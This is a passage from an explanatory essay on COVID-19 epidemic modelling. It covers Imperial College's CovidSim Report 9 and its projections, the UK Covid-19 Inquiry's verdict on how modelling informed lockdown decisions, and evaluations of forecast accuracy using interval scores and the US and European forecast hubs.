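After 2020 the three-part formula was no longer enough, because vaccines and earlier infections had changed the susceptible share, new variants had raised R0, and transmission varied with the season. *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands* (Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues, 2025) allows for all of these. It estimates the combined effect of the Dutch measures by comparing the observed reproduction number with the one that would have applied without them.

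Suppose a new variant has an R0 of 4.5, summer reduces transmission by 10%, and 60% of people are still susceptible. Without measures, the reproduction number would be 4.5 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 2.4. If the observed value is 1.1, the measures have reduced transmission by 55%. Comparing 1.1 with the original strain's R0 of 3 would give 63%, but this would ignore the variant and count some of the effect of immunity and summer as an effect of the measures. The method estimates the combined effect of measures that were in force together, so it avoids the problem of separating them, which weakened Imperial's estimate for lockdown. But the 55% still includes the effect of people's own caution if the estimate without measures leaves it out.

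*Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a rapid review published in 2025, gathered studies of individual measures. The studies differed widely in design, setting and outcome, and many of the modelling studies did not give a numerical effect with an uncertainty interval. The reviewers therefore summarised the evidence in words and reported the direction of each effect.

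## Comparing policies before choosing one

In March 2020 ministers had to choose between policies before anyone could measure their effects. The best-known comparison was Imperial College's Report 9, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs)* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published on 16 March. It compared two strategies with doing nothing. *Mitigation* slows the epidemic but leaves the reproduction number above one, so the wave ends only when enough people are immune. *Suppression* brings the reproduction number below one and keeps it there until a vaccine arrives.

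### How CovidSim works

Imperial's team had built CovidSim, its individual-based model, to plan for pandemic influenza and adapted it for COVID-19. A run goes roughly as follows:

1. Create a population. Census data supply ages and household sizes, and other data supply the sizes of schools and workplaces and the distances people commute.
2. Introduce infections from early January 2020, and adjust their number until the simulated deaths match those recorded by 14 March.
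3. Let infectious people infect others at home, at school, at work or in the community. Each of these accounts for about a third of transmission if schools and workplaces count as one.
4. Give each infected person an outcome that depends on age, such as a mild illness, a hospital stay or death.
5. Run the simulation again with restrictions that change how often people meet.

Ferguson and colleagues set R0 at 2.4, based on early growth in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They assumed an average of 6.5 days between one infection and the infections it causes. In their model of the British population, 4.4% of infected people would need a hospital bed, 30% of those would need intensive care, and half of the intensive care patients would die. The overall infection fatality ratio was 0.9%, with a range of 0.4% to 1.4%.

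Most of these values came from China, from early hospital reports or from doctors' opinions. The team doubled the number of contacts in schools because this reproduced the share of children infected in past influenza pandemics. They also assumed that children passed on the new virus as much as adults did.

They then simulated five measures:

| Measure | Assumed change in contacts | Assumed compliance |
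|---|---|---|
| People with symptoms isolate for 7 days | 75% fewer outside the home | 70% |
| Their households quarantine for 14 days | 75% fewer in the community, twice as many at home | 50% |
| People over 70 keep their distance | 50% fewer at work, 25% more at home, 75% fewer elsewhere | 75% |
| Everyone keeps their distance | 25% fewer at work, 25% more at home, no change at school, 75% fewer elsewhere | Included in the figures |
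| All schools and 75% of universities close | 50% more at home for students' families, 25% more in the community | Included in the figures |

The modellers also simulated a ban on mass gatherings. It had little effect, because people spend much less time at such events than at home, at work or in bars and restaurants.

### Deaths under each strategy

The table gives the results for an R0 of 2.4. The ranges for suppression depend on how early the restrictions start.

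| Strategy | Deaths in Britain | Peak intensive-care beds needed in Britain | Deaths in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 510,000 | 180,000 | 2.2 million |
| Mitigation: isolation, quarantine and distancing by over-70s | about 250,000 | about 60,000 | 1.1 to 1.2 million |
| Suppression: isolation, quarantine and distancing by everyone | 85,000 to 98,000 | 9,700 to 11,000 | not given |
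| Suppression: isolation, distancing by everyone and closed schools | 12,000 to 53,000 | 1,200 to 5,700 | not given |
| Suppression: all four of these measures | 8,700 to 39,000 | 1,200 to 4,900 | not given |

Britain could provide about 5,000 intensive-care beds in an emergency. The best mitigation policy would have halved deaths but still needed many times more beds than Britain could provide, so Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". They gave death tolls under suppression only for Britain, but wrote that the American results were similar in kind.

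The report was inconsistent about whether suppression required closing schools. According to its summary, suppression needed at least isolation, household quarantine and distancing by everyone, and school closures might have to be added. The discussion included school closures in the minimum but left out household quarantine. The table supports the discussion, because suppression with schools open needed about twice as many beds as Britain had.

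Suppression might have to last 18 months or more, so the team also simulated restrictions that switch on and off. Isolation and quarantine stay in force throughout. Distancing and school closures begin when the number of new COVID-19 patients in intensive care passes a threshold, such as 200 in a week, and end when it falls to a quarter of that. The team used intensive-care patients because hospitals tested the sickest people most completely. These are the results for all four measures with a threshold of 200:

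| R0 | Deaths over two years | Peak intensive-care beds needed | Share of time with distancing and closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 14,000 | 1,900 | 57% |
| 2.2 | 17,000 | 2,300 | 64% |
| 2.4 | 24,000 | 3,200 | 74% |
| 2.6 | 30,000 | 3,400 | 83% |

If a government imposes restrictions whenever admissions pass a threshold, a faster-spreading virus triggers them sooner and keeps them in force for longer. A government could therefore adopt this rule without knowing R0 exactly and still expect to have enough beds, although it could not tell the public how long schools would be closed. The rule works only if the restrictions are strong enough to bring the reproduction number below one. With schools open, peak demand rose from 3,500 beds at an R0 of 2.0 to 16,000 at 2.6.

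### How the results reached ministers

Imperial's results went through several committees. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decisions, describes how SPI-M-O compared the work of several university teams and passed its conclusions to SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group. Patrick Vallance and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, then briefed ministers.

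The advisers therefore knew of Imperial's work before 16 March, but Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they had concluded only "in the last few days" that mitigation would fail. They had doubled their estimate of the need for intensive care after seeing data from Italy and Britain, and the health service had become more certain about how many beds it could add. On the day the report came out, the government advised household quarantine and social distancing. By the report's figures, even the older estimate of demand would have meant about four times as many intensive-care patients as beds under the best mitigation policy.

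Modellers had spent little time on stricter policies before then. John Edmunds of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine told the inquiry that SPI-M-O was slow to model lockdowns in detail because it was not clear to him that they were politically acceptable. Hallett blames this partly on the government, which had not told its advisers what it wanted to achieve or what it had ruled out. As a result, when ministers needed a lockdown, they knew less about it than about the milder options.

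Scotland and Wales had no models of their own. Scottish officials scaled down Imperial's modelling, which their chief statistician considered good enough for decisions on the first lockdown and hospital capacity. Welsh officials assumed that Wales's figures would be about 5% of the UK estimates. Neither method could show whether the epidemic in Scotland or Wales was at a different stage from the UK as a whole.

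### Which projections events could test

The estimate of 510,000 deaths assumed that Britain would impose no controls and that people would not change their behaviour. Ferguson and colleagues called that scenario unlikely and expected people to change their behaviour even without orders. Because Britain did act, nobody can check the estimate against what happened.

CovidSim's projected death toll depends very little on the model's detail. The final-size equation gives 88% infected for an R0 of 2.4, which means about 515,000 deaths in a country of 65 million people with an IFR of 0.9%. The match is partly luck, since CovidSim projected 81% infected, but it shows that the death toll depends mainly on R0 and the IFR, both of which researchers could measure.

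Later evidence supported the assumed infection fatality rate (IFR). Spain's antibody survey implied 0.8% to 1.1% outside care homes. The assumed R0 of 2.4 was too low. With 6.5 days between infections, it means that cases double about every five days, but London's hospital admissions were doubling every 3.4 days before lockdown. Over three weeks, infections grow about 18-fold at the slower rate and 72-fold at the faster one. A planner who relied on the slower rate would have overestimated the time available to act.

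Underestimating R0 hardly changes the projected death toll with no action, because most people catch the virus either way, but it matters much more for suppression. With all four measures and an R0 of 2.4, CovidSim projected at most 39,000 deaths in Britain over two years. England alone had about 48,000 by 1 July 2020, according to the inquiry's figures. The comparison is imperfect because the government did not follow the report's rule for switching restrictions on and off. But the real lockdown was stricter than the simulated measures, since it also kept many people away from work, and the death toll was still higher. The projection was also too low because the model did not simulate infection in care homes or on hospital wards, where many of the people who died caught the virus.

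The report was right that infections would rise again when restrictions ended. Britain had a second wave that autumn and was back in lockdown in November and January. This is weak evidence for CovidSim in particular, because any SIR-type model would have projected the same.

### Rerunning the code

When Imperial released a rewritten version of CovidSim's code in the spring of 2020, some software engineers called the code unreliable. The original was a single file of about 15,000 lines that the team had worked on for years. Stephen Eglen of the University of Cambridge then led an independent check that reproduced the main findings of Imperial's Report 9. Imperial has since published *CovidSim Report 9* (Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon), which contains Eglen's certificate and the files needed to recreate the report's tables.

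The check countered the claim that bugs had made the results impossible to reproduce. It could not show whether the inputs were right, because a program can exactly reproduce results based on a wrong R0.

*The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, *Nature Computational Science*, 2021) examined how uncertainty in the model's inputs affected its results. The researchers identified the 19 of CovidSim's 940 parameters that affected the results most, varied them together over plausible ranges, and compared the spread of the results with the spread of the inputs. The model magnified the uncertainty up to about threefold, so a 15% uncertainty in the inputs could become an uncertainty of about 45% in the projected deaths.

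CovidSim magnifies uncertainty in its inputs because epidemics grow exponentially. A small change in the time before people become infectious, or in how well distancing works, affects every later round of infection. Edeling and colleagues found that CovidSim matched the recorded deaths poorly even after they allowed for uncertain parameters. They concluded that modellers also need to consider errors in the model's structure and in the scenario.

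These results weaken some of the report's conclusions more than others. A threefold magnification cannot eliminate the difference between 510,000 deaths without action and 39,000 under the strictest suppression. But the projected peak of 4,900 beds was too close to the country's 5,000 to be relied on.

In *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (*BMJ*, 2020), Rice, Wynne and colleagues reran CovidSim with the information available in March 2020 and looked at results that Imperial had not emphasised. They found that the model would have forecast the first wave well with an R0 of about 3.5, and that adding school closures to some packages of measures increased the total number of simulated deaths.

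One of Report 9's own tables shows the same effect. Isolation, quarantine and distancing by over-70s reduced projected deaths by about 49%. When schools were closed as well, the reduction was only 29% to 32%, or roughly 90,000 to 100,000 more deaths. But closing schools also lowered peak demand for intensive-care beds, which was 69% to 81% below the no-action level instead of 67%.

Closing schools mostly prevents infections among young people and their families, few of whom would have died. Fewer people are therefore immune when restrictions end after three months, and a second wave begins. It reaches older people once they have stopped distancing, and they are much more likely to die.

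The simulation does not show that closing schools increased deaths in reality, because its mitigation policies ended after a few months and nobody in it received a vaccine. Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, so a measure that postponed infections until after that could prevent deaths rather than only delay them. Rice and colleagues' result still mattered to anyone who planned to lift restrictions without a vaccine, because the policy that best protected hospitals that spring was not the one with the fewest deaths overall.

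### Why a fitted curve cannot stand in for a simulation

A policymaker who avoided all these assumptions by extending a curve could have been misled when restrictions changed. London's hospital admissions fell by 6% a day under lockdown but by only 2% a day once restrictions eased. Extending the first trend for eight weeks would have predicted a fall to about 3% of the starting level. At the slower rate, admissions would fall only to about 33%, roughly nine times as many patients.

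The Cleveland Fed's *Two Approaches to Predicting the Path of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) compares IHME's first model, a curve defined by three numbers, with an Ohio State University model that guided Ohio's governor. Its authors, who are economists, grant that a curve is simple and useful for estimating new infections over a few weeks. But the three numbers do not represent contact or infection, so a user cannot work out how they would change if a state closed its bars or required masks.

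An official deciding whether to close schools while cases are rising could fit one curve to counties that closed their schools and another to counties that kept them open, then measure the difference. This would require many examples of both choices in similar circumstances. Even then, as with other comparisons between places, the official would need to know why each county made its choice, which can't be learned from the curves.

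The Ohio State model adds a network of contacts to an SIR model. Each person is linked to a limited circle, such as family and colleagues, so the virus can spread quickly through one cluster before it reaches another. Different policies change different parts of the model. Contact tracing cuts the links around known cases, while masks make transmission less likely across all links. A fitted curve would represent each policy with the same kind of added parameter.

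This flexibility did not make the model more accurate. The Ohio State forecasts from March were no better over several months than IHME's, and both missed the second rise in cases. After such a failure, a curve-fitter can look for a curve with two peaks, whereas a network modeller has to ask which assumption about contact or behaviour was wrong. The Cleveland Fed economists still see this as an advantage of network models, because the modeller may learn something useful for the next decision.

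### Effects that modellers put in themselves

The economists were right that comparing policies requires a model of how they work, but the model's estimates of how well they work may still be wrong. In CovidSim, the modellers assumed that distancing by everyone would reduce contacts outside home, school and work by 75%. They had no data on how Britons would respond to such a request, since no British government had made one.

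A small change in the assumed reduction in contacts can reverse a model's conclusion about a policy. With an R0 of 2.4, a policy that cuts contacts by 60% lowers the reproduction number to 0.96, and the epidemic shrinks. If the policy cuts contacts by only 55%, the reproduction number is 1.08 and the epidemic keeps growing. With an R0 of 3.5, which fitted the first wave better, even a 60% cut leaves it at 1.4. A prediction that a policy will achieve suppression may therefore only restate the modeller's assumption about compliance.

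The ranking of measures also depended on the model's assumptions. Closing schools helped suppression a great deal in CovidSim, partly because the model doubled contacts in schools, an assumption borrowed from influenza. If children had passed on the virus less than adults, closing schools would have achieved less. Running the model more times could not have shown whether they did.

The simulation gave ministers new information. The modellers entered changes in contact, and the simulation calculated their consequences over time. It showed that closing schools for three months could raise the total number of deaths, and that a threshold based on intensive-care admissions would keep demand within capacity across a range of R0 values. These results follow from how infection and immunity build up, and few people could have worked them out unaided.

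The assumption about what people do without orders is harder to defend. Edmunds told the inquiry that models are "relatively crude tools", and Hallett notes that they usually treat behaviour as constant unless a policy changes it. Neil Ferguson explained that few models try to predict changes in behaviour because modellers do not understand them well enough. Leaving out voluntary caution makes every policy look more effective than it would be, as it did in Imperial's later estimate of deaths averted in Europe.

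### How often scenarios matched reality

From December 2020, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub tried to compare policies and other conditions more systematically. It gave several modelling teams the same scenarios and combined their projections for the following months. A typical round had four scenarios, made by combining two possibilities for each of two uncertain factors, such as fast or slow vaccination and a new variant that spread a little or a lot more easily. Because the teams used the same scenarios, any differences between their results came from the models.

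Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) assessed nearly 1.8 million scenario projections in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub*. A projection can miss because its scenario doesn't come true or because the model is wrong about what follows from that scenario. To separate these errors, they compared the scenarios' assumptions with later events, then examined the projections for periods when the assumptions had held.

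On average, scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks. That is longer than the few weeks for which forecasters normally trust their predictions, but much shorter than the two years Report 9 covered. The scenarios usually failed because an unexpected variant arrived.

While the scenarios' assumptions stayed close to what happened, the combined projection was more reliable than any single model, and its intervals contained about the expected share of later observations. The hub's method of combining the models helped, because it pooled their probabilities rather than averaging the ends of their ranges. If one model projects 100 to 200 deaths a week and another projects 300 to 400, pooling gives a range of 100 to 400, which reflects the disagreement. Averaging gives 200 to 300, a range to which both models assign little probability.

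This is the best evidence that projections over several months can be useful, but it doesn't show whether they correctly predict the difference between policies, which a minister also needs to know. At most one scenario in each round comes true, so a model could be badly wrong about a policy the country rejected even if it was accurate for the one adopted. For example, if events matched the fast-vaccination scenario and its projected deaths were accurate, nobody could check the projection for slow vaccination or the difference between the two.

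The hub also began after the first lockdowns, when its teams had months of American data, so its record cannot show how much to trust a single model built in the first weeks of a new disease.

### The costs outside the models

Ferguson and colleagues expected the costs of suppression to be enormous, but wrote that they did not consider the ethical or economic implications of their strategies, which left a large gap in the comparison. With an R0 of 2.4 and a threshold of 200 intensive-care patients a week, adding school and university closures to the other three measures reduced modelled deaths over two years from 90,000 to 24,000. It also kept schools closed about three quarters of the time, or roughly a year and a half in total, but the report did not estimate the effects of closing them for that long.

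SAGE and SPI-M-O had no remit to analyse the economy, and the government relied on the Treasury rather than setting up an equivalent group for economics. Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told the inquiry that the Treasury had no "ready-made tool kit" for a pandemic. It estimated some effects of individual decisions, such as how closing schools would affect parents' ability to work, but not how much a lockdown would reduce jobs or output, or the economic cost of avoiding one.

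Lombardelli's reason was that nobody could predict how people would behave. The epidemiologists had the same problem but still produced scenarios. In October 2020 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, was still writing, "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis".

In September 2020 a Treasury briefing called a proposed short lockdown "catastrophic" for the economy but, as Hallett points out, did not analyse what would happen without one. If infections kept rising, frightened customers would stay at home and sick employees would miss work even without a lockdown. Comparing a lockdown with a normal economy therefore exaggerates its cost, just as comparing it with an epidemic in which nobody changes their behaviour exaggerates its benefit.

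Economists have built "epi-macro" models, which simulate the epidemic and the economy together. In these models, people work and shop less when the risk of infection rises, which slows the virus and reduces output. The Economics Observatory's *how did treasury policy makers approach the economic response to covid 19* treats the Treasury's decision not to use such models as a key question for the inquiry. Lombardelli considered a single combined model unworkable, but the inquiry heard evidence that one was possible, and Hallett recommends developing the capability.

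A combined model would have all the uncertainties of both the epidemic model and the economic one. Its users would also need to understand it. In January 2021 officials distributed a simple epidemic model to government departments for teaching. The Treasury modified it. Angela McLean, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, told the inquiry that she had no confidence in the Treasury's ability to modify the model, having found serious flaws in another Treasury model.

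A good model of this kind could show ministers the quantities on both sides of a decision, such as the months of schooling lost and the deaths prevented by closing schools, but ministers would still have to decide how much of one to accept for the other. In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, her statement on publishing the report, Hallett found that none of the UK's four governments had sufficiently examined the effects of school closures on children's education and health. Starmer (2025), responding as prime minister, repeated her finding that the advice had lacked "proper economic and social modelling".

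### The inquiry's verdict on modelling

The inquiry's main criticism was that ministers often treated scenario projections from epidemic models as forecasts. It did not fault the use of the models, which Hallett calls essential for policymakers.

The worst example came in the autumn of 2020, when the government publicly justified the second lockdown with several reasonable worst-case scenarios that modellers had drafted. These scenarios describe the worst that could realistically happen if the government took no countermeasures. When the epidemic turned out milder, newspapers and some politicians accused the modellers of failed predictions. Ferguson told the inquiry that critics came to portray modellers as "relentlessly over-pessimistic doom-mongers".

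Matt Keeling of the University of Warwick said that politicians often asked questions beyond the scope of any model, but that modellers also struggled to explain uncertainties clearly. Vallance said that departments had overwhelmed SPI-M-O with requests to model very specific policies in more detail than the evidence could support. Some members also criticised how the group worked. Leon Danon of the University of Bristol thought that modellers from Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated it, and Mark Woolhouse of the University of Edinburgh thought that its search for consensus left ministers with too few options.

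Hallett largely defended the consensus, arguing that ministers faced with competing experts would have had to pick one. She recommended that future minutes state how confident the group is and why it is uncertain, and that decision-makers and their press officers take a short course on scientific and modelling concepts at the start of an emergency.

The inquiry's most quoted finding came from a model. Hallett said in her statement that "the evidence suggests" England would have had about 23,000 (48%) fewer deaths by 1 July 2020 if lockdown had begun a week before 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's press notice, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, is worded less cautiously, stating that "modelling shows" there "would have been" that many fewer deaths.

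Locking down a week earlier starts the decline from a lower level, so it reduces deaths by roughly the factor by which infections grew during that week. If infections had still been doubling every 3.4 days, they would have grown about fourfold, and an earlier lockdown would have prevented about three quarters of the deaths. The estimated 48% reduction implies that infections only about doubled, which is plausible if people had begun to keep their distance after the advice of 16 March. If infections had already peaked before the lockdown, as Wood's reconstruction suggests, the reduction would probably have been smaller.

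GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (2026) attributes the 23,000 figure to Ferguson's team at Imperial and reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson of Oxford attacked it, arguing that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact. A commentator for UnHerd (2025) had already complained that the inquiry refused to consider peer-reviewed research on lockdowns and mortality.

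Heneghan and Jefferson are right about the wording of the press notice. A lockdown on 16 March is a hypothetical scenario, and Hallett's statement gives the estimate without a range. The inquiry criticised ministers for mistaking scenarios for predictions, so it should have presented its own scenario more carefully. But their objection is about how certain the number is, and doesn't show that an earlier lockdown would have made no difference. If infections were still growing that week, stopping the growth sooner would have meant fewer deaths in that wave.

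The UK Covid-19 Inquiry rejected the view that the governments were wrong to impose a lockdown on 23 March, because it found that they had no choice by then. It added that milder restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary if they had started sooner. The inquiry gave no figure for deaths under this alternative, although it would have burdened the public least.

The estimate also stops on 1 July 2020. Report 9 projected that the more successfully a country suppressed its first wave, the larger the next one would be without a vaccine, so some of the 23,000 might have caught the virus in the autumn or winter instead. How many of them would then have died depends on government policy in those months and how soon they could be vaccinated, which the estimate doesn't account for.

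## Scoring forecasts against what happened

Anyone can check a forecast once its target date has passed. Holmdahl and Buckee had no such checks in May 2020, when they recommended statistical models for the next few weeks and mechanistic models for longer horizons. Researchers have since scored hundreds of thousands of archived forecasts, and some researchers have directly tested whether the type of model affected accuracy.

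### Baselines and interval scores

Suppose 500 people die in a state this week and 450 die next week. A model that forecast 500 would be only 11% too high, but so would a guess that nothing would change. Evaluators therefore compare each model with a naive *baseline*. For US deaths, the usual baseline uses the latest weekly count as its central forecast for every future week, with a range based on past week-to-week changes.

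Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the prediction intervals, shows whether a model's ranges are honest. It can't be the only test, because a forecaster can capture almost everything by giving very wide ranges, as IHME's first model did on 17 April 2020. The *interval score* penalises both width and misses:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance between the outcome and the interval

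The interval score adds the width of a forecast interval to a penalty, which is 2/α times the distance from the interval to the outcome. The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. The value of α is the probability that the interval leaves out, so it is 0.2 for an 80% interval, and each death outside the interval adds 10 points. Lower scores are better. If 230 people die, an 80% interval of 100 to 200 scores 100 + 10 × 30 = 400, while one of 50 to 300 scores 250, so the wide interval scores better. If 180 people die, both intervals contain the outcome, and the narrow one scores better, at 100 compared with 250.

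The multiplier of 10 encourages forecasters to report the limits they believe. Raising the upper limit by one death always adds 1 point for width, but removes 10 points if the outcome lies above the limit. Raising it therefore improves the average score only if the chance of such an outcome is more than 10%. Forecasters get the best average score by setting the upper limit where they believe the outcome has a 10% chance of being higher, and the lower limit where they believe it has a 10% chance of being lower.

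The *weighted interval score* (WIS) combines several intervals with the median forecast. It multiplies each interval score by α/2, adds half the distance between the median and the outcome, and divides the sum by the number of intervals plus one half. If both forecasts in the example had a median of 150, the narrow one would score (40 + 40)/1.5 = 53 and the wide one (40 + 25)/1.5 = 43. American evaluators used 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%.

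The weighted interval score (WIS) is measured in deaths, so a forecast for California usually scores worse than one for Vermont because more people die there. Evaluators often report a relative WIS, which compares a model's score with the baseline's and adjusts for teams forecasting different weeks and places. A relative WIS of 0.8 means 20% less error than the baseline.

### The hybrid models of spring 2020

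Two hybrid models became prominent that spring. One was IHME's model of May 2020, whose new SEIR component let it produce a second wave. Its "most likely" scenario also assumed that governments would respond to rising deaths. As Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan describe in *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (2022), the model introduced restrictions in its simulation once projected deaths in a place passed 8 per million people a day.

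The other hybrid came from Youyang Gu, a data scientist who worked alone. Gu ran a simple simulation of infection and used machine learning to find the parameters that best reproduced the recorded deaths. Rahmandad and colleagues ranked both hybrids among the most accurate models of US deaths at longer horizons, and Gu's was also among the best at shorter horizons.

*Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman et al., 2021) compared seven models that covered more than five countries and whose past forecasts were available. The most recent versions of the models had a median error of 8.0% in forecasts of deaths six weeks ahead, and no model's error was much above 10%.

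These errors look small partly because they are measured on cumulative deaths. If 100,000 people have died and 10,000 more die over the next six weeks, a forecast of 15,000 new deaths is 50% too high for those weeks but makes the total only 4.5% too high.

Errors grew quickly as forecasts extended further ahead. For forecasts released in October 2020, the median error across all the models rose from 1.0% at one week to 26.9% at twelve. IHME's hybrid model had a twelve-week error of 24.6%, close to the best. But including a mechanism did not guarantee accuracy that far ahead. In an earlier version of the comparison, using July forecasts, Imperial's model had a twelve-week error of 98.8%, compared with 23.7% for IHME's. At eight weeks ahead, the models missed the date of peak deaths by 29 days on average, which is broadly consistent with the work on Spain's first wave.

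### The US Forecast Hub

In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Each week, modelling teams submitted forecasts in the same format, so nobody could adjust a forecast after seeing the outcome or choose which of their forecasts to publish. The hub also combined the submissions into a single forecast, called an *ensemble*, which the agency used in its public communications.

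Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 of the hub's models on weekly deaths over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The forecasts looked one to four weeks ahead. Eighteen models had less error than the baseline. This table gives a selection of the results for the 50 states:

| Model | Approach | Relative WIS | Outcomes inside 95% intervals |
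|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | Combines the submitted forecasts | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass MechBayes | SEIR-type | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen pypm | Equations for infection and its outcomes | 0.64 | 86% |
| Georgia Tech DeepCOVID | Neural network | 0.75 | 84% |
| Carnegie Mellon TimeSeries | Statistical | 0.78 | 77% |
| IHME SEIR | Hybrid | 0.79 | 59% |
| Los Alamos GrowthRate | Statistical | 0.85 | 83% |
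| Hub baseline | Repeats last week's deaths | 1.00 | 88% |
| Robert Walraven ESG | Skewed bell curve | 1.13 | 51% |
| University of Michigan RidgeTfReg | Regression | 1.18 | 63% |
| UCLA SuEIR | SEIR-type | 1.37 | 31% |

The two individual models with the lowest error both represented transmission, even though the forecasts covered four weeks or less. Brouwer and colleagues' description of mechanistic models as "notoriously poor at forecasting" fits UCLA's model but not these two. Some statistical models were more accurate than the baseline and others were less accurate. A hospital manager who followed the advice of May 2020 and chose any statistical model could have picked one that did worse than assuming no change.

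Policymakers needed reliable intervals as well as accurate central forecasts. The central forecasts from IHME's hybrid model had 21% less error than the baseline's, but only 59% of outcomes fell inside the model's 95% intervals. Anyone who treated the upper limit as a realistic worst case would have had too few beds or staff far more often than a 95% interval implies.

Using more types of data did not reliably improve forecasts either. Of the seven individual models with a relative WIS of 0.75 or less, four used information beyond counts of cases, hospital patients and deaths, such as mobility data, and three did not.

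Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. The baseline lost accuracy even faster, so more models beat it at four weeks (19) than at one week (11). Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state, and their error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. Most of the increase came from outcomes above the predicted range, because the models did not allow enough for a new wave.

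### Forecasts during surges

The models did worst when the epidemic changed direction, which is when hospitals most need a good forecast. Cramer and colleagues found that forecasts were generally too low while deaths were rising and too high while deaths were falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes.

Sudhakar and colleagues found that the University of Texas SIR model, by contrast, tended to forecast too many hospital patients, intensive-care patients and deaths at longer horizons and during surges. They attributed this to the SIR framework, in which infections keep multiplying until immunity slows them or the modeller lowers the contact rate. A model will overshoot the peak of a surge if it projects the latest growth rate forward, and will miss the start if it reacts slowly to new data.

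A model judged only on these turning points can easily do well for the wrong reason. A forecaster who predicts every week that deaths will triple will look accurate in the weeks before a surge, despite being far off the rest of the time. Cramer and colleagues therefore give results for particular waves alongside the scores for the whole period.

### A less favourable result for case forecasts

*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* (Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the same hub's four-week-ahead forecasts of confirmed cases. About two-thirds of the models failed to beat a baseline in which cases stayed the same, and a third failed to beat one that continued the trend in a straight line. No type of model was best in every wave. Chharia and colleagues questioned whether a public health agency should publish such forecasts on its website, where they appear to have official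 approval.

Cramer found that most models beat a similar baseline, but that evaluation scored forecasts of deaths rather than cases. Deaths follow cases by several weeks, so a rise in cases helps modellers predict deaths later that month. Modellers have no equally good early signal for cases. In *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (2023), Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues found the same difference at the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, set up in March 2021. The hub's ensemble became less accurate from one to four weeks ahead for cases but stayed about equally accurate for deaths. They advised readers to give less weight to case forecasts more than two weeks ahead.

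Chharia and colleagues also used percentage errors, which penalise forecasts that are too high more than those that are too low. A forecast of three times the outcome has an error of 200%, while a forecast of a third of the outcome has an error of 67%. This favours a baseline that never predicts growth over a model that sometimes predicts too much. One extreme forecast can also dominate an average. In the third wave, the models they called hybrid had an average error of 1,421%.

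Their categories are another reason to be careful when comparing model types. They counted Northeastern University's large simulation of travel and infection as a hybrid, and the hub's own baseline as an ensemble. The finding that many case forecasts were no better than assuming no change is more reliable than this comparison.

### How far ahead the advantage changes

Rahmandad and colleagues looked for the point at which mechanistic models become more accurate, using 490,210 forecasts of weekly US deaths from 61 models. The forecasts were made between April 2020 and March 2021 and reached up to 20 weeks ahead. The researchers sorted the models by type and compared their errors for the same place, date and horizon. They scored only the central forecasts, not the intervals.

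Statistical models were more accurate than ordinary SEIR-type models for forecasts up to four or five weeks ahead, and less accurate beyond that. Of the large evaluations, this one most closely matches Holmdahl and Buckee's proposal.

One group of mechanistic models did better than the statistical ones at both ranges. Before each forecast, their modellers adjusted the simulation to match the latest data, a step called *state-resetting*. Suppose a simulation that started in February has 2,000 infectious people by October, while recent deaths and cases imply 3,000. Without a reset, the forecast starts a third too low, however good the equations are. A statistical model avoids this error because it starts from the latest counts.

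The short-term weakness of mechanistic models therefore seems to come largely from how modellers connected them to data, which they can change while keeping the mechanism. The evidence is not conclusive. Only about 9% of the hub's teams used state-resetting, and Rahmandad and colleagues acknowledge that those teams may simply have been more sophisticated. All the teams also forecast the same few American waves, so a team that guessed one correctly would score well in many states at once.

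To test the features separately, Rahmandad and colleagues built a small model called SEIRb. It has only the four SEIR states, but its transmission rate responds to deaths:

β = β0 × w / (1 + α × f)^γ

Here β0 is the normal transmission rate, w is the effect of the weather, and f is the death rate as people perceive it, which lags behind the actual rate. The parameters α and γ set how strongly people react. When γ is one and the weather has no effect, this is the same kind of rule as the simple one in which people halve their contacts when deaths reach a certain level.

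Researchers ran SEIRb for 46 dates and 53 states and territories, using only the deaths and cases recorded by each date. SEIRb ranked second among the models for forecasts more than five weeks ahead. Without the response to deaths, it did much worse than the median of the hub's forecasts and worse than most individual models. State-resetting improved forecasts up to about eight weeks ahead but not beyond.

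SEIRb's designers had the advantage of already knowing that the epidemic had come in waves. Every version of the model shared that advantage, so comparing the versions is more informative than looking at SEIRb's rank. The comparison suggests that adding infection and immunity to a model does little to improve a forecast of several months if the model leaves out how people respond.

The same response helps explain why the baseline is hard to beat. People become more cautious when deaths rise and less cautious when deaths fall, which keeps bringing Rt back towards one. When Rt is one, deaths stay about the same, as the baseline predicts.

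### Adjusting for difficulty in Europe

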